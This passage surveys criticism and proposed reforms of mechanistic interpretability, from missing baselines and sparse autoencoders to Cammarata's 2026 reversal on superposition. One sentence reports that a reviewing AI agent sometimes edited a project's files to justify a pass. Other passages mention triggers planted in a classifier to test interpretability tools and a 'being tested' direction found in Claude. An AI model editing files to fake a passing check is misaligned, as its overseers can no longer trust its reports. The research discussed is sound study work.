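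These results are strong evidence against inferring how a network works from the classes its neurons prefer. They are weaker evidence against curve detectors, because a network with no neuron devoted to dogs might still need to find curves. Leavitt and Morcos also recommended that researchers study patterns across many neurons, which work on SAEs later tried to do. Their 2020 paper deals with saliency maps, measures of selectivity and pictures of what excites a neuron. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard to more recent work. It finds that causal and mechanistic studies do better than the older methods, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable, but that many current interpretations still fall short.

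The field's vocabulary is still loose. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings for "mechanistic", and "feature" has no agreed strict definition. This looseness also makes some numbers hard to interpret. Cammarata says that the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is regarded as one thing. A critic who estimated 60% might disagree about the network or only about what counts as one thing.

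### Selected evidence

Leavitt and Morcos blame much of the trouble on pictures. A striking image makes people feel strongly that they have understood something, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Intuition is also a poor guide in spaces with thousands of dimensions. For example, most values drawn from a bell curve lie near its centre, but nearly all points drawn from a thousand-dimensional version lie in a thin shell far from the centre.

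Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how generating an image to explain a neuron can mislead. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. If a researcher has a computer generate the image that should excite the neuron most, the result may be a plain grey square, because grey is the centre of the distribution, even though almost no real sample of noise looks like that. The researcher would then label the neuron "grey". People who look through many pictures by eye also tend to pick those that suit their idea. Leavitt and Morcos compare this to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own preoccupations in an inkblot.

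In 2023 critics within the AI safety community made the same complaint about work on circuits. A network has so many neurons and weights that some groups of them will seem to fit together by chance. *Zoom In* picked out a few that made sense and explained how they worked, without correcting for how many others it could have picked. The published pictures of what excites a neuron were also much easier to describe than pictures for randomly chosen neurons. The critics also said that researchers tended to study simple behaviours whose solution a person could guess in advance, and seldom explained why they had chosen one behaviour over another, so readers could not tell how many others they had tried without success.

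These are good reasons to distrust a single attractive example. They are weaker where researchers followed up the example, and the same critics accepted that the later, more detailed study of curve detectors left little room for plausible doubt. Starting from a promising case is normal in any science, but it becomes a problem when the evidence for a general claim consists of cases chosen because they looked promising.

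SAEs were supposed to reduce this risk, because they find features without anyone specifying what to look for. *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap song from June 2026 that Potts annotated at length, argues that they don't. If researchers don't get the features they expected from an SAE, they change the settings and train another. Doing this often enough amounts to training the method on their expectations. The notes also discuss concepts that fail to appear in the SAE's dictionary. Such a concept may be missing from the model, or the SAE may have missed it, and the only way to investigate is to train again, which is expensive.

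### Missing baselines

A researcher who finds structure in a network should know how much structure the same method would find where none exists. Leavitt and Morcos complain that interpretability papers often leave out this comparison. Their main example is the saliency map. Several methods for making these maps gave nearly the same picture after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

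Critics draw an instructive example from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running video games, disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded which games stopped working. Some transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. These transistors carry out elementary operations that are not specific to the game, but by the usual logic of such experiments they would be classed as "Donkey Kong transistors".

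This is awkward for mechanistic interpretability, because disabling a transistor is an ablation, a method the field also uses. The claim that a certain transistor is necessary for *Donkey Kong* is causal, falsifiable and true. The mistake is to infer from it what the transistor is for. Asking only whether a claim can be refuted would not expose this mistake, though it is obvious to anyone who already knows how the chip works.

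The premise is too sweeping if it means that nobody in the field runs such checks. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts and his colleagues have compared their causal methods with random baselines since their earliest work on them. The notes treat the danger as serious because the larger a network's activation vectors are, the more likely a powerful method is to find a direction matching almost any target. Their best defence so far is to require that a finding carry over to new cases, which structure found in random networks generally fails to do.

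### Rewording and replacement

When a neuron also responds to something unexpected, a researcher can drop its label or widen it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that the field's literature makes widening too easy. The literature contains many claims such as "this head is an induction head", and a sceptic can't tell from such a claim alone whether someone has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. The example is a little unfair, because anyone can check for an induction head by giving a model a random sequence twice and seeing where the head attends. The study's remedy is to set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The study credits these thresholds with three of its most useful results, including a negative answer to a conjecture it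 had set out to test.

Potts's song makes the accusation against a whole line of research. Its verse against SAEs says that their advocates "scale back the claim, change the name". According to the notes, this refers to Google DeepMind's move from complete reverse engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability and to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. Transcoders are also sparse networks, but they imitate a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single set of activations. The notes concede that it is not really fair to call the two methods the same. The song's next verse attacks the causal methods that Potts himself works on.

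Google DeepMind's team reported that its prediction about SAE classifiers had failed and openly announced its change of direction, so neither case is a good example of a hidden failure. Popper wanted scientists to behave like this. Lakatos would also ask whether the pragmatic programme predicts anything that the old one did not, and that question is still open.

The complaint that results do not accumulate is better supported. Writers on AI safety forums argued in 2025 that saliency maps, the study of single neurons and SAEs had each become popular and then stalled when later work showed that much of the apparent insight was noise or held only in selected cases. They called this potentially negative progress, because researchers spend their time refuting old findings instead of building on them.

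Their explanation is that interpretability inherited its habits from the rest of machine learning, where most research has public benchmarks, such as the ImageNet test for image classifiers. Bad ideas get low scores and are dropped, so researchers can work fast with weak statistics and still make progress. No benchmark measures whether somebody has understood a network, so a mistaken interpretation can survive for years unless the researchers who proposed it look for the mistake.

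The history of SAEs in *Methodological disaster zone* fits this account. In that history, enthusiasm for SAEs rose and fell faster than the evidence justified. The field was almost synonymous with SAEs from May 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that brought every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge, until March 2025. Potts wrote in August 2024 that there was no record of successes to justify such a rapid convergence. According to the paper, negative evaluations from outsiders made little difference. Opinion turned only when influential people who had worked on SAEs began to criticise them, and it turned so sharply that some researchers lost interest in the whole field.

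Researchers can build partial substitutes for a benchmark by planting a known answer in a network. One group hid 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which made it misclassify images, and tested whether nine interpretability tools would help people pick the right trigger from a list. Even with the better tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. Researchers can't be sure what a network trained in the ordinary way has learned, but one forced to learn a particular method may no longer resemble the networks that people use.

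### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complexity

The best-known attack on the field, Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argues instead that the field's goal is probably intractable. Neural networks are complex systems, with vast numbers of parts joined by weak non-linear connections, and scientists don't usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they chose one parking space over another.

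The core of the argument is that models are too large to explain briefly. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to work with, perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary could cover the main patterns, but it would leave out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those cases account for much of the model's complexity, and safety problems tend to arise in them.

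This is a strong argument against claims about whole models, even if researchers' practices are sound, but it is much weaker against claims about labels and circuits. Saying that certain neurons detect curves doesn't require compressing a terabyte. Understanding also doesn't have to fit into a paragraph, since programmers understand large systems by knowing how they are organised and looking up parts as needed. Whether networks are organised in a way that permits this is an open question, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the field assumes they are.

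Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that none of the field's celebrated results has held up. They cite saliency maps, a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, Google DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs, and a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In that study, DeepMind researchers worked intensively for months to find a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so the explanation was at best partial. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on more than a decade of work in the field as roughly nonexistent. They would continue the research with less funding and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

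They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It identifies patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed dangerous knowledge. However, they do not apply to their own method the tests they set for the others, and the article lists the method's successes but none of its failures.

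The two approaches are also closer than the article suggests. A pattern of activity across many neurons is a direction, and *Zoom In* defined features as directions. Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, much as a representation engineer would, and then subtracted it from the model. Supporters of the two approaches accept much of the same evidence. They disagree mainly about strategy, and in particular about whether researchers must also work out how the network computes such a direction and uses it.

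### Whether the premises fit together

A claim that researchers have repeatedly refuted is falsifiable, though it may have other faults. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments is a list of failed tests. Saliency maps failed when researchers randomised the network, and the BERT neuron's pattern vanished when they tried other text. In 2026 Cammarata re-examined the car detector that *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition, found that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and withdrew the interpretation.

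The critic can avoid the contradiction by directing the two complaints at different claims. Results refute particular labels and circuits, but no result can refute the belief that networks are understandable. This is accurate, but it is also true of respectable sciences, because what Lakatos called the core of a research programme is never tested directly. Popper's account of Marxism suggests a more serious version of the charge, in which a claim starts out testable, fails, and is then revised so that it predicts less. To prove that, a critic would have to compare earlier and later versions of the same claim. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not try to, since in their examples researchers mostly abandoned one method for another.

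The same history can also support opposite conclusions. Leavitt and Morcos note that some of the people who exposed flaws in saliency methods designed more robust ones, which also turned out to have serious flaws. They take this to show how much science depends on repetition and replication. Hendrycks and Hiscott see money spent without results. Both can be right, because a field can correct its errors honestly and still make no progress.

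Failing to solve an intractable problem is different from pretending to solve it, so intractability alone would not make the field a pseudoscience. In the nineteenth century, physicists built delicate instruments to detect the ether, the medium they thought carried light. The ether did not exist, but their work was still science. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about complexity, funders have a reason to spend their money elsewhere.

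Of the five premises, only the one about undefined terms can be checked largely by reading, and it is correct for "feature" and "mechanistic". Whether particular claims are too vague to be wrong is a separate, empirical question. The other premises are about what researchers do and how often. To establish them, someone would have to compare published examples with randomly chosen ones, run the methods on untrained networks, follow individual claims after they failed, and see which early results later work still relies on. The critics mostly offer examples. One of the few counts, from 2023, found that none of the papers with "interpretability" in the title at a leading machine learning conference in 2021 had tested its method on a task of practical value. There were only four such papers, and none was about circuits.

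Even if all five premises hold, they may not distinguish this field from others. The notes to *Methodological disaster zone* compare it with post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Reports attributed some supposed breakthroughs there to test questions leaking into the training data, but researchers in that area carried on without declaring a crisis. Potts thinks that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than anyone else in AI, and denies that their field is in worse shape than the rest. If that is right, a critic who calls it pseudoscience on these grounds has to say the same of much of machine learning.

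## The case that it is a young science in need of stricter standards

Several researchers accept most of these complaints but see mechanistic interpretability as a young science whose standards haven't kept up with its claims, rather than as pseudoscience or a dead end. Since mid-2025 they have published a series of proposals for raising those standards.

### A paradigm in crisis

People often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers gather facts more or less at random. Once they have one, they use it to solve puzzles, until they find so many anomalies that they start to question their basic assumptions. Kuhn called this a crisis, and it ends when most researchers move to a new paradigm.

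Sharkey (*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, 2025) argues that the field has had a paradigm from the start, borrowed from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Both already held that networks represent things, and that these representations can overlap and be spread over many neurons. The field's methods also have precedents in neuroscience. Neuroscientists were looking for the stimuli that most excite a neuron in 1959, and they have long disabled parts of brains by burning or cooling them.

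Within this paradigm Sharkey sees two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute just by showing that a network contained interpretable structure. That wave ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons, which neuroscientists had known about since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and by June 2025 Sharkey thought it was in crisis too. Researchers lacked a definition of a feature, and they had found that small SAE dictionaries missed features, while the features in large ones split into others. The final setback was Google DeepMind's report that its SAE classifiers had performed disappointingly.

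On this view, the succession of failed methods that critics hold against the field is what Kuhn would expect in any science. But a degenerating research programme would look much the same, so much depends on whether the next method resolves the anomalies. Sharkey's candidate is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The method defines a feature as whatever property of the input activates a component. Sharkey acknowledges that it isn't yet scalable or robust enough to prove itself. One commenter, Adam Shai, rewrote part of the argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and thought it worked about as well, which suggests that the break with the second wave is small.

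*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the opposing view with a parable. Someone studies a component that responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and decides that it must be polysemantic. Anyone who knew thermodynamics would suspect that it tracks a single quantity, entropy. Similarly, researchers without the right concepts could correctly list everything a neuron responds to and still misunderstand it.

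The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both think the present concepts aren't good enough. Sharkey also grants that the question is subjective, that the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning, and that the answer may not affect what anyone should do next.

### Help from philosophers

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should use the work philosophers have done for decades on some of the terms the field uses loosely. "Feature", for example, sometimes means something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content. A critic who draws this distinction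 can say that a study correctly found that a model tracks its user's age but misidentified the direction that carries the information.

Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of parts. Researchers tend to worry when a larger SAE splits a feature into several, because they assume that only one dictionary can be correct. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a set of parts by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

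This would remove some of Sharkey's anomalies without any new method. It could also make claims harder to refute, because a researcher whose features are missing from another dictionary can reply that the two dictionaries serve different purposes. To prevent that, researchers would have to state each dictionary's purpose before they see the result.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Other reformers borrow from the study of cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual), and evidence from one level can't establish a claim at a higher one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, that is an association and doesn't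 show that the layer computes the decision. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention, and it gives the researcher a way to control refusal on the prompts tested. But other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and this one may not work on new kinds of attack. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change inside the model would have made it refuse a prompt it complied with.

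Causal effects are easier to test in networks than in patients, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't both give someone a drug and withhold it. But calling one part "the refusal mechanism" implies that no other part could have had the same effect, which remains hard to show.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them in 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) used language that can be read as claiming more than the method can show. Most were one level too high, as when researchers patch activations and say they have found "the circuit". About 12% were two levels too high, typically because a paper treated a probe's result as proof that the model "encodes" something. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate of such claims, and applied papers had the lowest.

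These numbers measure word choice. The scheme puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level even if a paper's authors meant only that a probe can read the information, and even if they wrote "may encode". Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, and the fact-checking against the original papers covered 43 claims. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting cases that rested only on the field's usual phrasing, the share fell to 47%. They warn readers not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. It better supports the critics' complaint about undefined terms, since someone outside the field can't tell which meaning an author intended.

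### Assumptions in the open

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions under which their data would support them. Economists are expected to do this when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Interpretability researchers tend to report a score instead, such as a circuit's faithfulness. A high score means that the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour, but a rival explanation might score just as well.

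One of Lin and Liu's examples is a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". To accept that the circuit causes the model's answer, a reader has to assume that it includes every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate a route that is normally idle, and that the chosen score measures the right behaviour. Lin and Liu would require authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what kind of evidence supports it. Authors would then list their assumptions in the paper, explain what could count against each, and discuss what follows if they fail.

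Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions. Five papers used a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The two that kept them separate were both critiques of existing methods. In a second audit, of 30 papers, Lin and Liu again found no dedicated section. They counted either 19 or 26 papers that put a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between their two coders.

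The larger audit is weaker than it looks, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and couldn't tell from these whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They also agreed poorly about whether papers disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The ten-paper audit did cover the main texts, but only one person searched them, and Lin and Liu had picked the papers deliberately. Lin and Liu also wrongly say that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, when that team used a one-layer transformer. The audits do support the narrower, unsurprising conclusion that sections on assumptions are not customary in the field.

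### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

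Under this proposal, a researcher has to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average of D(q(C), S_e(q)) over questions q drawn from μ

where μ is the chosen distribution of questions, q(C) is the network's actual answer to question q, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. For the model that answers currency questions, each question might ask which code it will produce when somebody replaces its Colombia activations with those for another country. The admissible explanations might be circuits with at most ten parts, and D might be 1 for a wrong code and 0 for a right one.

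Critics tend to lump together several distinct faults in circuit explanations. If even the best circuit of a given size has a large error, no circuit of that size can explain the behaviour. If the chosen circuit changes whenever the researcher draws new prompts, the estimate is imprecise, and the paper should report how much it varies. If several incompatible circuits share the lowest error, the explanation isn't identifiable, and the researcher should report all of them. Finally, the error may measure something other than what the paper claims, which is the mismatch Joshi and colleagues looked for.

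Méloux and colleagues consider the lack of a unique explanation the deepest of these problems, because better estimates of uncertainty don't remove it. For probes and SAEs, they recommend narrowing the range of admissible explanations. For circuits, they recommend testing the network further with more targeted interventions.

The checks can take little compute, even for large models. A researcher can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activations, run the same method again, and see whether it still finds something. Twenty such null baselines are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers would be able to see the choice.

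### Pass marks and reruns

Jordan McCann, who argued in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* for setting numerical thresholds in advance, applied four of them to an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation had to match the model's outputs and weights almost exactly, and to predict the effects of patching and of ablating each part with correlations above 0.99.

The explanation's error on outputs was 1.74 times the limit, so McCann reported a failure. The three passes were very weak evidence. The weights matched because McCann had built the explanation from the model's own weights. The original method of predicting patching effects gave correlations of only −0.63 to 0.59 across five models, so McCann replaced it with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity. McCann discloses all of this and tells readers not to count these passes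 as evidence about the mechanism. On separately trained models, where the tests could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. Researchers therefore need to check that a test can fail, as well as fix its threshold in advance.

Reviewers would notice more problems of this kind if they ran the code, but they seldom have time. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns a project's experiments, compares the results with the written report and tests whether the findings carry over to new inputs or models. Of the 30 interpretability projects they tried it on, over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, which the code had calculated from only the first 20 examples, while the full dataset gave 0.72. Another claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.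 The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found, plus 51 they had missed. When the agent could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

The 90% is not a failure rate for published research. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, a project counted toward the 90% if it failed a single checklist item, and many failures had causes such as missing software packages. Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts. The reviewing agent needed supervision because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. A rerun can confirm a number but can't show that the researcher interpreted it correctly.

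In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for review to continue after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, which a third study later reconciled. Researchers already share failed replications and criticisms, but in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could post such results, use them to argue over guidelines, and trace each claim back to the assumptions and experiments behind it. The platform would warn anyone following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

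Of these proposals, this one most directly addresses the complaint that results don't accumulate. But it needs people to do a lot of checking for little reward. Lan and colleagues hope that a public record of good reviews would help researchers' careers, as public code helps programmers.

### Grades for four kinds of method

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets out three standards for interpretations, each tied to a practical use. To repair a fault, engineers need a falsifiable claim about its cause. To detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer, they need a reproducible interpretation, which here means one that still holds on new kinds of input. To anticipate faults nobody has seen yet, they need an interpretation that makes predictions.

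The paper's main example is a model that translates "doctor" into Spanish as a masculine noun. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active on sentences about them could represent either "doctor" or "male". The model would be inferring gender from profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". To tell which reading is right, researchers need sentences about female doctors or male nurses.

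The paper's concluding table grades four families of method, and none of them meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Engineers train concept bottleneck models to predict concepts chosen by experts and to base their answers on those concepts. The "attention" row covers visualizations of which parts of the input a model's attention heads weight most. SAEs do badly on reproducibility because their features depend on the data. In one case, a refusal feature found using chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

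*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives no scoring procedure, so its grades are informed opinion, and other informed people disagree with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, gave SAEs a passing grade on falsifiability. The table also has no row for circuits or activation patching, the methods most characteristic of the field, so it can't show that nothing in mechanistic interpretability meets the three standards.

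### Objections and adoption

The most common worry about checklists is that they create false rigour, and McCann's three empty passes show how easily this can happen even to someone careful. Lin and Liu expect some authors to paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions, and want reviewers to watch for this. Bai and colleagues found yes-or-no items brittle when the evidence was mixed. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be treated as one consideration among many, and never as a certificate of correctness.

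Standards adopted too early can also fix a mistaken assumption in place. If conferences had made SAE papers compete on reconstruction and sparsity in 2024, researchers would have spent even more effort improving two scores that, as Joshi and colleagues point out, don't show that the features are the right ones. The reformers also disagree about fundamentals. Sharkey wants to stop treating features as the basic unit, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct set of units. A standard based on either view would count against work based on the other. Disclosure rules carry less of this risk, because authors can state an assumption before anyone knows whether it is true.

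Exploratory research also needs freedom. Nobody could have set sensible pass marks for curve detectors before knowing that networks contained them. Méloux and colleagues therefore exempt work that aims to generate hypotheses, and Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims. Both exemptions are reasonable but easy to abuse. An author could label a paper exploratory, or replace "causes" with a vaguer verb, and still leave readers with the same impression. The exemptions would work better if reviewers also required such papers to draw modest conclusions.

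Very little of this is binding so far. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit experiments, and their own platform had no users yet. Lin and Liu have asked the main machine learning conferences to add assumptions to their submission checklists, which already cover statistical significance and whether others can reproduce the main results.

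The other efforts are voluntary. Some groups, including Potts's, compare their methods with random baselines. The ARBOR project lets researchers share partial results and find collaborators, and Second Look Research replicates published studies in interpretability and AI safety. McCann has applied the four pass marks to one study, and Bai and colleagues have released the code for their reviewing agent.

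## Are the central terms precise enough to be wrong? The case of superposition

Critics and reformers agree that "feature" and several other terms are too loose. This does serious harm only if it stops researchers from rejecting false claims, and the history of superposition is a good test of whether it does. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons, so nobody can fully test for it without deciding what a feature is. The hypothesis guided much of the research on language models after 2022. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped propose it, argued that the field had misread the evidence.

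### The neuron and the circuit behind the hypothesis

*Zoom In* based the idea of superposition on two findings in InceptionV1. One neuron responded to both cats and cars, and the car signal seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer.

The cat-and-car neuron is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks, because a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose cats raise the activations of two neurons, and cars raise the activation of the first but lower that of the second. The first neuron responds to both, but the network has only two features in two neurons and can separate them perfectly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this arrangement and two others, one in which a network represents features non-linearly and one in which it represents inputs compositionally without having features at all. The car circuit was better evidence,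 because the network seemed to have lost its car neuron but kept the information about cars.

*The Story So Far*, a popular account of the field, illustrates this kind of storage with pairs of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so they store no more concepts this way than with one neuron per concept, but four neurons make six pairs and 512 make 130,816.

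In a four-neuron version, a cat sets neurons 1 and 2 to 0.71 (1/√2) each and leaves neurons 3 and 4 at zero. A later neuron that detects cats multiplies the first two activations by 0.71, adds the results and gets 1. The same calculation gives ½ for each of the four pairs that share one neuron with "cat", and 0 for the pair that shares none. If every later neuron subtracts ½ and applies a ReLU, only the cat reading stays above zero. But if the input also contains a sofa, which the network stores in neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are at 0.71. All six pairs then give a reading of 1, so the readings don't determine which two things are present.

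Every neuron in this example helps represent three unrelated features, so labelling neurons one at a time would not work. But each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at once, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could in principle find them. This was the argument for the method. Storing "cat" in a pair of neurons achieves nothing unless some later neuron reads that pair, so the example also predicts that wherever there is superposition, there should be later neurons that read the stored features.

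In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data with sparse features, and found that the networks learned to overlap them. This showed that superposition can happen, but not how much occurs in a large language model. Two results from 2023, both of which Cammarata recounts, made single neurons in language models look unpromising to study. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By May 2024 Anthropic had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million features.

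### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. It was the only example of its kind in *Zoom In*, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. They assumed that later neurons would read the hidden car signal back out, but none does, so the prediction about readers fails in the case that introduced the hypothesis. Cammarata now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

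Cammarata also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the neuron should respond to a drawn V without a cat or car, and much less to a cat's face with the V edited out. The explanation also has to account for why cat legs excite the same neuron.

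The larger argument is about InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. If the network mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, only more neurons or fewer concepts should help. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary, later improvements to the architecture, but kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that flaws in the old design had overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools had made those layers seem less interpretable than they were.

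Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, the neurons in the small networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific cars.

Both experiments could have produced the opposite result, which makes them better evidence than the original circuit. But they still depend on someone judging whether a neuron is "easily interpretable", or whether it responds to one broad category or a mixture. "Vehicles" is clearly a category and "cats and cars" looks like a mixture, but "things with a V shape" could be classed as either.

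Cammarata proposes that the remaining odd combinations arise through recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting new features during training, each related to one it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

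This explanation could easily be stretched to fit almost any neuron, because a researcher can connect almost any two concepts through a chain of small steps. Watching the neuron during training constrains the explanation much more, since "diy" then has to appear after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata first saw hints of this process in work published in 2021, but had no way to watch neurons grow then. More recently, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that they spread to related concepts rather than picking up arbitrary ones.

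### From 1.7% to 90%

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not on the same scale, because they come from different models and different tools, and the 2023 scores were for whole neurons rather than poles. A neuron that is positive for French and negative for computer code would count as one neuron with two functions under the old method, but as two poles with one function each under the new one. There are good reasons to count poles, because a neuron's negative activations push the model's running total in the opposite direction from its positive ones. But this choice raises the figure whatever the network is like. Researchers could score the 2023 models again with the 2026 tools to find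 out how much of the remaining difference comes from better tools and how much from better models.

The figure also depends on how far down a neuron's range of activations a researcher looks. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. For the same network, a researcher could report one job (the Titanic), three related jobs, or one broad job (travel in the age of steam). Similar idioms in two languages raise the same problem. According to Cammarata, the precise number matters little, and the essay gives one mainly because early readers felt lost without it.

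Errors in the tools can also push the estimate down. An automated tool attributed several unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

*NeuronScope* (2026), published nine months before Cammarata's essay, takes nearly the opposite view of neurons in language models. It treats many as responding to several distinct, often unrelated patterns, and warns that forcing a single description on such a neuron produces a vague generalisation. This is the main danger for the 90% estimate, since a researcher can give almost any neuron one job by choosing a broad enough label. Researchers can expose this problem by asking people to predict the neuron's behaviour from the label, but not by counting jobs.

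Cammarata thinks the more important question is why things share a neuron. In the small samples that Cammarata examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. This figure bears more directly on superposition than the 90% does, because under superposition the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so a neuron's contents should look close to random.

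### Judging neurons by what they do

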